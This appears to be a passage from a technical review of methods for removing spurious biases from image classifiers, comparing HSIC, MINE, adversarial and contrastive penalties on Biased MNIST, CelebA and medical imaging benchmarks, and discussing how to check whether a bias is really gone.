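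A second test, on predicting gender from 1,253 photographs of faces without relying on skin shade, shows how much the judgement of a method can depend on the measure. With one pretrained network, Kim and colleagues' adversary lowered the estimated mutual information between features and shade from 0.40 to 0.28 but raised the squared distance correlation from 0.17 to 0.32. The correlation adversary lowered both, to 0.13 and 0.12. With another pretrained network, Kim and colleagues' adversary gave a lower distance correlation than the correlation adversary did.

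### Estimating mutual information with MINE

Mutual information compares the real pairs of features and colours with the pairs that independence would produce, as HSIC does, but through the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. It is zero exactly under independence and needs no kernel. The difficulty is that nobody knows the probability distribution of a layer's features. MINE, the mutual information neural estimator of Belghazi and colleagues (2018), avoids the probabilities by training a network T that assigns a score to each pair:

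I(Z; B) ≥ max over T { E_real[T(z, b)] − log E_shuffled[exp T(z, b)] }.

The first average is over the real pairs in the batch, and the second is over pairs made by shuffling the colours. For the tinted backgrounds, the best T is log 1.5 for the blue and red pairs that occur, log 3 for the grey pair and minus infinity for pairs that never occur. The bound then equals the true mutual information, 0.637. A network that gives every pair the same score produces a bound of 0. A low MINE value can therefore mean either that the features are independent of the colour or that T is poorly trained, the same ambiguity as with an adversary.

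Ragonesi and colleagues try to keep T well trained with a long inner loop:

1. Repeat K times: draw a batch, compute its features, shuffle a copy of the bias labels and update T to raise the bound.
2. Draw another batch and compute the cross-entropy and the bound.
3. Update the encoder to lower the cross-entropy plus λ times the bound, and the classifier to lower the cross-entropy alone.

They set K to 80 for coloured digits and 40 for photographs of faces. T is trained to raise the same quantity that the encoder is trained to lower, so their claim that the estimator does not compete with the encoder is only partly right. The gradient does differ from an adversary's. The first term of the bound has a gradient of constant size with respect to each real pair's score, however well T separates real pairs from shuffled ones, so extra training of T doesn't leave the encoder without a signal. The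 bound can also grow without limit, so they clip its gradient to stop it from dominating the classification loss.

The method worked best with discrete bias labels, few features, large batches and plain gradient descent instead of the Adam optimiser. Using few features with a ResNet-50 meant adding a layer that reduced them to 128.

Ragonesi and colleagues choose λ without unbiased validation data by taking the largest value at which the network still fits the training set and the estimated mutual information falls. On the digits, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1 lowered the estimate and raised test accuracy, but made training less stable. The same rule could work with HSIC. When Bahng and colleagues trained ReBias at ρ = 0.997, unbiased accuracy rose as HSIC fell. But the rule can also pick a bad model. In the video experiments of Kobayashi and colleagues, the version with the lowest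 HSIC relied on scenery more than most of the others.

Seo, Lee and Han (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation*, make the penalty conditional with the identity

I(Z, Y; B) = I(Z; B | Y) + I(Y; B).

The last term doesn't depend on the network, so it is enough to give T the label along with the features and lower the usual bound. On the CelebA task of classifying hair colour, with gender as the bias variable, the estimator raised accuracy on the worst-classified group from 53.2% to 67.4%. Replacing 20% of the training labels with random wrong ones, which needs no bias labels, gave 66.9%. The estimator had a clearer advantage over label noise on images of birds pasted onto land or water, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 52.3% to 72.2%, compared with 58.2% for label noise.

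### What HSIC gains and loses by having a formula

HSIC requires no second network to design, train or keep in balance, and it always gives the same value for the same batch, kernels and bandwidth. Ye, Lu and Yu (2025) prefer it to MINE for these reasons in *Dual-Alignment Knowledge Retention for Continual Medical Image Segmentation*, though they use HSIC to preserve dependence between features rather than remove it.

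A drawback of HSIC is that the kernel and bandwidth fix in advance which kinds of dependence count. An adversary's architecture limits it in a similar way. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* notes that the dependence an adversary targets varies with the class of adversary. A linear adversary misses the same kinds of dependence as a linear kernel on the features, but a larger network can adapt to whatever form the remaining dependence takes, unlike a fixed kernel.

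The other difference is that shrinking the features changes HSIC but not mutual information. In the earlier batch with one tight cluster per colour, shrinking the features tenfold cut HSIC from 0.175 to 0.0022, while the mutual information stayed at log 2. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) uses this difference to construct two cases with equal HSIC and different mutual information, which proves that the two measures need not rank networks in the same order.

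Mutual information's indifference to scale can also be a disadvantage. Cerrato and colleagues point out that a deterministic network can keep all the information in its input whatever its weights. If every image has its own feature vector, the exact mutual information between features and colour cannot fall, even when the information about colour remains only in the last decimal places. MINE is useful in such cases because its network has limited capacity and cannot detect such small differences.

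Limited memory can also favour an adversary. Its cross-entropy is an average over single images, so an engineer can add up gradients from many small batches and get the same result as from one large batch, apart from the effects of batch normalisation. HSIC and MINE can't be split exactly in this way. Ragonesi and colleagues accumulated gradients when large batches would not fit in memory, but the logarithm in the MINE bound makes this an approximation.

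### The coloured-digit test

Kim and colleagues designed a test with coloured digits on a black background. Each digit class has its own average colour, and every training image gets a colour from a normal distribution around that average, with standard deviation σ. The value of σ sets the difficulty. When σ is small, colour identifies the class almost perfectly, and as σ grows, the classes' colours overlap more. The 10,000 test digits have random colours.

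Ragonesi and colleagues used a network with two convolutional layers and gave MINE the colour as a string of 24 bits. The table shows test accuracy, averaged over three runs for plain training and MINE.

| σ | Plain training | Alvi and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | MINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 47.6% ± 0.5 | 67.6% | 81.8% | 86.4% ± 5.2 |
| 0.025 | 54.2% ± 0.4 | 71.3% | 88.2% | 92.5% ± 2.0 |
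| 0.030 | 66.4% ± 0.7 | 79.4% | 91.1% | 95.9% ± 0.8 |
| 0.035 | 72.0% ± 1.0 | 82.5% | 92.9% | 97.3% ± 0.3 |
| 0.040 | 78.5% ± 0.3 | 86.8% | 93.6% | 97.5% ± 0.1 |
| 0.045 | 83.8% ± 0.2 | 89.0% | 95.4% | 98.0% ± 0.1 |
| 0.050 | 87.0% ± 0.1 | 91.7% | 95.5% | 98.2% ± 0.1 |

All three methods helped at every level, and MINE performed best at each one. Its lead over Kim and colleagues' adversary at σ = 0.020 is smaller than its variation between runs, but its leads from σ = 0.030 upwards are much larger than that variation. The adversaries' figures come from earlier publications and have no error estimates, so some of the difference could be due to tuning.

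MINE's advantage disappeared on photographs. Ragonesi and colleagues trained gender classifiers on two sets, one of young women and older men and the other of older women and young men, with age as the bias variable. On neutral test data, MINE scored 87.2% after training on the first set and 74.5% after training on the second, while Kim and colleagues' adversary scored 86.7% and 74.5%. Ragonesi and colleagues used only 2,000 training images because plain training on the full sets already did much better than the published baselines. This further weakens the comparison with published results.

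*Learning Bias-Invariant Representation by Cross-Sample Mutual Information Minimization* (2021) tested another estimator on the same digits and reported its largest gains at small σ. A version with a different mutual-information estimator did worse, so the choice of estimator matters in this approach, much as the choice of kernel matters for HSIC.

### Two benchmarks on medical images

*Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (Müller, Fay and colleagues, 2024) compared MINE, distance correlation and a gradient-reversal adversary under the same conditions. One task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in Morpho-MNIST, a version of MNIST with thin and thick strokes, with stroke thickness as the bias variable. The other was to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, in CheXpert chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the bias variable. In each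 training set, 95% of the images were bias-aligned, while in the most demanding test set, 95% were bias-conflicting.

For MINE and distance correlation, the encoder produced four features. Two had to predict the label and two had to predict the bias variable, and the penalty pushed the two pairs towards independence from each other. The adversary worked on all four features together.

On the inverted digits, plain training reached 79.3% accuracy, distance correlation 87.1%, the adversary 89.7% and MINE 94.2%. On the inverted X-rays, the area under the ROC curve was 45.8% for plain training, 53.4% for distance correlation, 67.4% for the adversary and 87.7% for MINE. Rebalancing, which repeats images from the rare combinations until all combinations are equally common, reached 88.4% on the digits and 79.8% on the X-rays without any penalty term.

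Müller and Berens extended the comparison in February 2026. They added retinal scans with an artificial image filter as the bias variable, a penalty based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and combinations of each method with rebalancing. To measure leakage, they predicted the bias variable from the task features by a vote among the 30 nearest neighbours, so 50% means no detected leakage. Each cell in the table lists results for Morpho-MNIST, CheXpert and the retinal scans, in that order, and times are in minutes to convergence.

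| Method | Area under ROC curve, inverted test (%) | Bias predicted from task features (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 88 / 46 / 74 | 80 / 85 / 84 | 1 / 6 / 5 |
| Rebalancing | 97 / 84 / 90 | 84 / 67 / 80 | 1 / 2 / 6 |
| Adversary | 96 / 64 / 93 | 59 / 69 / 76 | 10 / 19 / 11 |
| Adversary + rebalancing | 96 / 72 / 92 | 55 / 61 / 65 | 3 / 8 / 12 |
| Distance correlation | 92 / 49 / 88 | 64 / 76 / 77 | 6 / 14 / 11 |
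| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 98 / 85 / 98 | 52 / 54 / 55 | 3 / 3 / 10 |
| MINE | 98 / 85 / 97 | 48 / 52 / 53 | 501 / 52 / 76 |
| MINE + rebalancing | 97 / 84 / 97 | 52 / 50 / 54 | 103 / 23 / 63 |
| MMD | 91 / 49 / 82 | 72 / 82 / 88 | 11 / 5 / 9 |
| MMD + rebalancing | 97 / 77 / 93 | 98 / 60 / 96 | 1 / 1 / 7 |

MINE was the only method that did well on all three datasets without rebalancing, but it took more than eight hours on the small digit images. Distance correlation with rebalancing matched it in three minutes. The gap was narrower on the medical images, where MINE took about eight to seventeen times as long.

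Defeating an adversary is poor evidence of independence. After adversarial training, a simple vote among neighbours still identified the image filter in 76% of the retinal scans.

Neither benchmark includes HSIC. The most similar measure they test is distance correlation, whose square is CKA with a distance kernel, so its results are the best available hint of how a normalised HSIC penalty would behave. They suggest that such a penalty may help little on its own when the bias is strong, but a lot on rebalanced data. The poor results for MMD are weak evidence about HSIC. Although HSIC is itself a squared MMD, it compares real pairs with shuffled pairs, whereas Müller and Berens's penalty compares the distribution of the task features with that of the bias features. Their penalty would be zero for two identical sets of features, despite complete dependence, and positive for two independent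 sets with different averages.

The benefit also depended on the strength of the bias. On Morpho-MNIST, no method gained much over plain training until more than 85% of the images were bias-aligned. At 98%, distance correlation alone gained about 10 points, while MINE, rebalancing, and distance correlation with rebalancing each gained 25 to 30. On the X-rays, the adversary without rebalancing got worse once more than 90% of the images were bias-aligned.

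### Rebalancing as a rival and a partner

Rebalancing needs the same bias labels as the penalties and hardly any extra computing time, so it is the baseline that a penalty has to beat. On the inverted X-rays, it came within a point of the best result. A related finding by Seo and colleagues suggests why rebalancing can do so well. When they kept a trained network's features fixed and retrained only its last layer on data resampled to balance the hair-colour classes, worst-group accuracy rose by 19 points, so the features already contained the useful information.

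The same finding shows that rebalancing can leave information about the bias in the features. On Morpho-MNIST, stroke thickness was slightly easier to predict from the features after rebalancing than after plain training. This may not matter for a single classifier, but it does if somebody later trains another classifier on the same features.

Rebalancing probably helps distance correlation because it removes the conflict between unconditional independence and accurate classification, as it would for an unconditional HSIC penalty. This doesn't fully explain the benefit, because the same conflict applies to MINE, which did well without rebalancing.

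One can weight the images' losses instead of repeating images. De Moura Matos and colleagues use a weight of 1/(Cρ) for bias-aligned images and (C − 1)/(C(1 − ρ)) for bias-conflicting ones, where C is the number of classes. For Biased MNIST at ρ = 0.99, these weights are 0.1 and 90. At ρ = 0.999 the second weight is 900, and the 60 bias-conflicting images receive nine tenths of the total weight. The Morpho-MNIST training set had 976 bias-conflicting images for only two combinations, so the results on it may not hold in such extreme cases.

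Penalties can also improve methods that focus on the worst-classified group. Seo and colleagues combined their conditional MINE penalty with Group DRO, which gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss. Worst-group accuracy rose from 77.6% to 85.4% on hair colour and from 72.4% to 76.9% on birds.

### The missing comparison on Biased MNIST

None of the published comparisons appears to test HSIC, an adversary and mutual information on Biased MNIST with all three using the bias labels.

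*FLAC* (2023) tests Kim and colleagues' adversary with bias labels and ReBias without them. From the weakest to the strongest of four bias levels, the adversary scored 86.0%, 72.5%, 57.2% and 18.2%, and ReBias scored 88.4%, 75.4%, 65.8% and 26.5%. ReBias scored higher with less information, but its advantage may not be due to HSIC alone, because it also uses a second, deliberately limited network. A contrastive method called BC-BB, which uses the bias labels to decide which images should have similar features, scored between 94.0% and 98.1%, so the best choice on this dataset may be none of the three approaches.

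Cerrato and colleagues use bias labels to compute a mutual-information penalty. They make each neuron in one layer output 0 or 1 at random, with a probability that the network computes, so that the information between a neuron and the colour has an exact formula. The penalty is the sum of this information over the neurons. Their method reached 96.0% accuracy at ρ = 0.99 and 90.6% at ρ = 0.995, compared with 88.1% and 76.0% in the published results for ReBias. The source of the gain is unclear, because they used a different network, tuned it separately, and did not report its accuracy without the penalty. They also claim that the sum is an upper bound on the whole layer's information about the colour. This is wrong in general because the sum, like any method that scores features one at a time, misses a colour that two neurons reveal only in combination.

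The broadest comparison, *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), is about fairness. It reports 45,079 experiments on ten tabular datasets and four face-image tasks. HSIC gave the best balance between accuracy and fairness, and the penalty weight controlled that balance predictably for most methods but not for the adversaries. The closest method to a mutual-information one was Prejudice Remover, an older penalty that does not use MINE. All the labels and bias variables were binary, and the fairness measures do not show how accuracy changes when a misleading correlation disappears.

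Reimers and colleagues tested all three methods on the crosses and squares described earlier, where conditioning on the label mattered more than the choice between HSIC and mutual information. Adversaries also have a mixed record on photographs. *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021) reports that Kim and colleagues' adversarial method had an unbiased accuracy of 79.2% on CelebA hair colour, slightly below the 80.3% of plain training.

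On this evidence, HSIC is easier to control than an adversary and takes much less computation than MINE, but nobody has shown that it removes a bias more completely than MINE does. The table lists suggested starting points. The suggestion for combining HSIC with rebalancing is based on results for distance correlation.

| Data and bias | Computing budget | Method to try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
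| Labelled categories, with many bias-conflicting images in every class | Small | Rebalancing alone | Close to the best accuracy on the X-rays in two minutes |
| The same, but other classifiers will reuse the features | Small | Rebalancing with HSIC or distance correlation | Rebalancing alone leaves the bias in the features |
| Labelled categories, with few bias-conflicting images | Moderate | Conditional HSIC or CIRCE, with stratified batches | An unconditional penalty would work against classification |
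| Continuous bias, such as age or the direction of light | Moderate | Conditional HSIC or CIRCE; otherwise a correlation adversary | Both use exact values, without sorting them into groups |
| Labelled categories, but memory for only small batches | Moderate | Adversary that also receives the class label | Its loss does not compare images with each other |
| Labelled categories and a small feature vector | Large | MINE, conditional if the bias is strong | Best results without rebalancing, but up to 500 times the training time |
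| No bias labels, but a limited network can detect the bias | Moderate | ReBias | The limited network replaces the labels |
| No bias-conflicting images at all | Any | Collect or create some first | The training data cannot show which cue is the right one |

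## Checking whether the bias is gone and whether the classifier is better

After training, an engineer needs to know whether the network now classifies unusual images correctly and whether its features still contain the colour. The two answers can differ, so each needs its own checks on images the network did not see in training.

### Accuracy for every colour and digit

Unbiased accuracy is the simplest measure. On Biased MNIST, it is the mean accuracy over the hundred colour-digit pairs, so a classifier that misclassifies every red eight and gets everything else right still scores 99%.

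The full ten-by-ten grid of accuracies would show that failure. Bahng and colleagues drew the grid for networks trained at ρ = 0.997. Off the diagonal, HEX and RUBi improved accuracy only on scattered pairs, while ReBias improved it fairly evenly. LearnedMixin's accuracy was close to zero along the diagonal. Its unbiased accuracy hardly reveals this, because the diagonal is only a tenth of the grid.

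Worst-group accuracy is the lowest value in the grid, and it is noisy because the 10,000 MNIST test images give only about 100 per digit-background pair. If the true accuracy were 90% for every pair, the lowest of the hundred measured values would still be around 82% by chance. Showing each test digit on all ten backgrounds raises the count to about 1,000 per pair.

This is seldom possible with photographs, and the groups in a photographic test set can differ greatly in size. The CelebA test set in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) has 180 blond men and 9,767 women who are not blond. A classifier that got every blond man wrong would lose less than two percentage points of accuracy on these two groups combined. Worst-group accuracy would reveal the failure, but with 180 images and a true accuracy of 85%, its standard error is 2.7 points, so small differences between methods are weak evidence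 that one is better.

### Reading the colour from frozen features

To check whether the features still contain information about colour, the engineer freezes the network, trains a new classifier to predict the colour from the features, and tests it on further images with random colours. If the colours instead depended on the digits, with ρ = 0.99, a new classifier that recognised only the digit would predict the colour correctly 99% of the time, so even features without any colour information would seem to contain it.

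De Moura Matos and colleagues therefore recoloured the training images at ρ = 0.1 for this check. They ran it on a network trained at ρ = 0.99, before and after applying their debiasing method BISE, which removes some of the network's filters. Digit accuracy rose from 88.9% to 96.1%, but the new classifier's colour accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 82.1%. Guessing would give 10%. *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports a similar result with two background colours. The colour accuracy of nearest-neighbour classifiers fell from 100% to 70.2% after debiasing, while digit accuracy rose from 94.7% to 95.6%.

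A new classifier can miss colour information in the features if it cannot represent the relationship between the features and colour. Linear, nearest-neighbour and small nonlinear classifiers miss different kinds of relationship, so it is worth trying all three and reporting the highest accuracy.

Being able to predict the colour from the features does not prove that the digit classifier uses it. Suppose the features consist of ten digit indicators and ten colour indicators, and the final layer gives the colour indicators a weight of zero. The colour can then be predicted perfectly from the features, but changing the background colour never changes the predicted digit. In *Fairness via Representation Neutralization*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) start from this distinction and ask whether debiasing only the final classifier can reduce discrimination while the features stay biased.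 That may be enough for a single classifier, but not if other classifiers will reuse the features.

The most direct way to test whether a classifier uses the background colour is to show it each digit on all ten backgrounds and count how often its prediction changes. In *BAdd*, Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2025) instead compared the features of copies of the same digit on different backgrounds. At ρ = 0.999, the average cosine similarity between copies was 0.416 for a plain network and 0.973 for their method. A high similarity is encouraging, but the features may still reveal the colour. For example, if every feature vector has a digit part of length 1 and a colour part of length 0.1 that points in a different direction for each colour, the similarity is 0.99, and a linear classifier can still read the colour perfectly.

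### A low penalty and a permutation test

A low HSIC at the end of training can also mislead even if the network hasn't shrunk its features. Suppose the images have two equally common colours and the network computes 100 independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. One feature is the colour, and the other 99 describe handwriting.

HSIC is only 0.0015 with a Gaussian kernel on the features, using the median distance as its bandwidth, and an exact-match kernel on the colour. The colour is one of about fifty differences between two typical images, so it has little effect on the Gaussian kernel's value. An exact-match kernel on the colour feature alone would give an HSIC of 0.25. Standardising the features would not help, since they already have the same variance, and normalising HSIC gives a CKA of only 0.10.

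A permutation test asks whether a value is larger than chance would produce:

1. Compute HSIC between the features and the colours of held-out images.
2. Shuffle the colours among the images and compute HSIC again. Repeat this 999 times.
3. Count the shuffles that give at least the original value, add 1 and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value.

In the example, with 256 images and the corrected estimator, the shuffled values have a standard deviation of about 0.00008. The true value of 0.0015 is far outside their range, so the test easily detects dependence that was hard to see from the size of the penalty.

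The shuffling has to match the independence criterion. If digit and colour are as correlated in the held-out images as in the training set, the engineer should shuffle colours only among images of the same digit, because otherwise even a perfect classifier would fail the test. At ρ = 0.999 this test has little power, since only about ten of 10,000 held-out images are bias-conflicting. Using randomly coloured held-out images avoids this problem.

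A non-significant result may just reflect too few images or an unsuitable kernel, so the test should include bandwidths that the training penalty did not use. But with enough images, even a trivial dependence becomes significant.

### Choosing λ without giving away the answer

Validation data usually come from the same source as the training data and carry the same bias. At ρ = 0.997, a classifier that uses only colour is 99.7% accurate on them, so choosing the penalty weight λ by validation accuracy may well lead to λ = 0.

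Unbiased validation images solve this, but they show that colour is the wrong cue, which is the information the training set lacks. Hong and Yang (2021) propose several of the strongest methods on Biased MNIST in *Unbiased Classification Through Bias-Contrastive and Bias-Balanced Learning*. For validation, they gave 10,000 training images random background colours. About 9,000 of these are bias-conflicting, compared with 60 in the whole training set at ρ = 0.999. An engineer who had such images would do better to train on them.

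Papers also differ in how much they disclose about tuning. *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (2022) lists the tuning criterion of several methods. The entry for ReBias is "Not specified", and the entry for EnD is a preprocessed validation set.

De Moura Matos and colleagues measured part of the effect by reporting BISE's results for two subnetworks: the one that did best on unbiased validation data and the last one that training produced. At ρ = 0.997, the selected subnetwork scored 90.8% and the last one 88.3%. The gap was much larger on CivilComments, a collection of online comments to be classified as toxic or not, where worst-group accuracy was 80.4% for the selected subnetwork and 67.9% for the last one. Selection accounted for more than half of the gain over the plain model on that dataset.

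Without unbiased data, several substitutes are available, and all of them are weak when the bias is strong.

- If the validation images have bias labels, the engineer can average accuracy equally over the colour-digit pairs. But 10,000 validation images at ρ = 0.997 contain only about 30 bias-conflicting ones, which gives a standard error of about nine points at 60% accuracy. Cross-validation over the training set would use all 180 and bring the error below four points, at the cost of training the network several times.
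- If they have no bias labels, a second network trained very briefly can supply approximate ones. De Moura Matos and colleagues train it for one epoch and treat its predicted digit as the colour label. This assumes that the network learns the bias before the signal.
- A fixed rule can replace validation, such as the one Ragonesi and colleagues use to choose λ for MINE, but it can pick a network that still relies on the bias.

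Whichever substitute the engineer uses, publishing the results for a range of λ lets readers see how much depends on the choice.

### The same plain network at 33.4% and 66.1%

At ρ = 0.997, the plain network scored 33.4% in the 2020 ReBias paper and 66.1% in the 2026 BISE paper. The 66.1% is higher than ReBias's score of 64.2%, and Hong and Yang's plain network came close to ReBias's score with 62.5%.

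The architecture does not explain the difference, because all three groups used the same four-layer convolutional network. Hong and Yang list 16, 32, 64 and 128 filters in the four layers, which gives 531,210 parameters, the same number that De Moura Matos and colleagues report. The training differed a good deal, as the table shows. The numbers of updates are calculated from the batch sizes and epochs.

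| Setting at ρ = 0.997 | Bahng and colleagues | Hong and Yang | De Moura Matos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Adam | Adam | Gradient descent with momentum |
| Initial learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 or 0.0001, depending on the loss | 0.1 |
| Learning rate divided by ten | Every 20 epochs | After one third and two thirds of training | After 80 and 90 epochs |
| Batch size | 256 | 128 | 100 |
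| Epochs | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Weight updates | About 19,000 | About 38,000 | 60,000 |
| Accuracy of the plain network | 33.4% ± 12.1 | 62.5% ± 2.9 | 66.1% ± 1.7 |

The most striking difference is how long each experiment trained at the initial learning rate, about 4,700 updates in 2020 and 48,000 in 2026. The two later groups also used weight decay, which Bahng and colleagues do not mention. The optimiser can matter too, since ReBias improved with AdamP. Chance probably played a part, because the three runs in 2020 varied widely and Chakraborty and Das got 48.6% from the same code. None of these groups changed the settings one at a time, so the main cause is unknown.

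ReBias might also have improved under the 2026 settings, so these results don't show that it does worse than no debiasing. Comparing each method with its own paper's plain network doesn't show which method is better either, because the ranking depends on the measure. ReBias gained more points than BISE (30.8 against 24.7), but BISE removed a larger share of its plain network's errors (73% against 46%).

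Results can also change when later papers copy or repeat them. Hong and Yang report 97.3% at ρ = 0.997 for their combined method, while Sarridis and colleagues list the same method at 82.8%. At ρ = 0.999 the two figures are 94.0% and 30.3%. The BISE paper lists RUBi at 43.0% for ρ = 0.995 and 90.4% for ρ = 0.997, the reverse of the original results, so the two columns seem to have been swapped. A fair comparison requires running every method in the same code, with the same optimiser, selection rule and random starts.

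### How newer methods work and where HSIC stands

Contrastive methods work on pairs of images, as HSIC does, but most of those tested here use both the class label and the bias label. Hong and Yang's BiasCon loss pulls together the features of images that show the same digit on different colours. For image i and such a partner j, the loss is

−log [ exp(zᵢ · zⱼ/τ) / Σ exp(zᵢ · zₐ/τ) ],

where the feature vectors have length 1, the sum runs over all the other images in the batch, and τ is a constant, here 0.07. The loss falls when the partner is more similar to image i than the rest of the batch is. Since suitable partners are rare, training samples bias-conflicting images more often.

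BiasBal, which Hong and Yang often combine with BiasCon, changes the classification loss. During training it adds log p(y | b), the logarithm of how often digit y occurs with colour b, to the network's score for that digit. At ρ = 0.99, this adds 6.8 more to the score of the digit usually paired with the colour than to the score of any other digit. Because the scores already account for colour, learning to use it does little to reduce the loss. At test time the network predicts without the added term.

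BAdd uses a similar idea inside the network. Just before the final layer, it adds features that encode the colour to the encoder's features. These added features come either from bias labels or from a separate classifier trained to predict the bias. The classifier can then handle bias-aligned images from the added features alone, and the remaining errors push the encoder to use shape. Afterwards, BAdd removes the added features and refits only the final layer.

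*EnD* (Tartaglione, Barbano and Grangetto, 2021) uses bias labels to make the features of same-coloured images perpendicular and to align the features of images that show the same digit in different colours. Hong and Yang object that EnD keeps pushing apart two images of a red 3 even after the network has learned shape. An unconditional HSIC penalty has the same fault. FairKL, from *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2022), instead uses bias labels to make an image's distances to bias-aligned images and its distances to bias-conflicting images follow similar distributions.

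BISE leaves the weights of a trained network unchanged. It learns one number for each of the 240 filters and uses it to keep or remove that filter. The objective combines the reweighted cross-entropy described earlier with a penalty on the colour information that the auxiliary classifier can extract. In a test at ρ = 0.99, the reweighting alone gave 96.0% accuracy, the penalty alone 91.1% and both together 96.1%. Nearly all the gain in accuracy therefore came from the reweighting, and the penalty mainly helped remove more of the network.

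The table gives each method's unbiased accuracy as its own developers reported it.

| Method | Bias labels in training? | ρ = 0.997 | ρ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReBias (HSIC) | No | 64.2% | 22.7% |
| EnD | Yes | 83.7% | 52.3% |
| BiasCon | Yes | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| BiasCon with BiasBal | Yes | 97.3% | 94.0% |
| FairKL | Yes | 96.2% | 90.5% |
| BAdd | Yes, or a classifier that predicts the bias | 96.3% | 91.7% |
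| BISE | Yes | 90.8% | 15.7% |
| BISE, then further training of the weights | Yes | 95.9% | 60.5% |
| BISE with approximate labels | No | 90.4% | – |

The last column, ρ = 0.999, is safer to compare because the plain networks trained by Bahng, Hong, De Moura Matos and their colleagues all scored between 10% and 12% there. ReBias is more than 70 points behind BiasCon in that column, far too much to attribute to the optimiser. Part of the gap must come from the labels, and the results do not show how well HSIC would do if it were given the true colours.

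Missing labels cannot fully explain why ReBias does poorly at ρ = 0.997. BISE reached 90.4% there with approximate labels, or 90.0% without selection on unbiased data. SoftCon, a version of BiasCon that measures colour differences with a 1 × 1 network like the one in ReBias, scored 88.6% according to De Moura Matos and colleagues. But Biased MNIST suits approximate labels unusually well, because each colour belongs to one digit and a briefly trained network almost always predicts that digit. Textures in photographs would be harder to recover this way.

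Contrastive losses can also help without any information about the bias. In *Context-Enriched Contrastive Loss*, Deng and Yang (2025) combine a term that separates the classes with one that pulls together two altered copies of the same image. They report a 22.9% improvement on Biased MNIST, but their baseline is earlier contrastive losses rather than the plain networks above.

### When there is more than one shortcut

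Removing one bias can lead a network to rely on another. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (Li, Hoogs and Xu, 2022) introduced Multi-Color MNIST to test for this. Each image has a left and a right background colour, and both are associated with the digit. In the experiments that De Moura Matos and colleagues compare, the left colour is the one usually associated with the digit in 99% of the training images, and the right colour is in 95%.

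DebiAN and LfF both work without bias labels. DebiAN, the method from the same paper, alternates between training a network to find biases and training a classifier to unlearn them. LfF ("learning from failure") gives more weight to images that a deliberately biased network classifies poorly.

| Method | Both colours usual | Only the right unusual | Only the left unusual | Both unusual | Average |
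|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 100% | 97.2% | 30.3% | 5.2% | 58.2% |
| LfF | 99.6% | 4.7% | 98.6% | 5.1% | 52.0% |
| DebiAN | 100% | 95.6% | 76.5% | 16.0% | 72.0% |
| BISE, then further training | 100% | 97.5% | 71.1% | 13.7% | 70.6% |

The plain network mostly followed the left colour. LfF almost eliminated that dependence, but its network followed the right colour instead. An engineer who checked only the left colour would have seen accuracy on images with an unusual left colour rise from 30.3% to 98.6%, and might have concluded that the bias was gone. Every method in the table also does badly when both colours are unusual, which the averages obscure.

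Testing each bias separately can also miss a much larger loss of accuracy when the biases act together. On UrbanCars, a set of artificial images in which both the background and a nearby object are correlated with the type of car, Sarridis and colleagues report that DebiAN lost 14.9 points of accuracy when the background was unusual for the car, 10.5 when the object was unusual, and 69.0 when both were.

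FB-Biased-MNIST colours the digit as well as the background. When each colour matched the digit in 99% of training images, the plain network scored 25.5%, FairKL 42.0% and BAdd 69.5%. FairKL and BAdd both score about 98% on ordinary Biased MNIST at the same correlation level. If the two colours vary independently for each digit, only about six of the 60,000 training images have both an unusual background and an unusual digit colour.

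With an HSIC penalty, the engineer can use the joint kernel described earlier for both colours, and should check accuracy for every combination in the test data. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) instead divide the training images into groups according to their effect on the model's bias and treat each group as a separate task. Their algorithm adjusts the groups' weights during training and aims for a point where no small change to the network would improve all the groups at once. One group can still have poor accuracy at such a point, so the engineer has to check each group here too.
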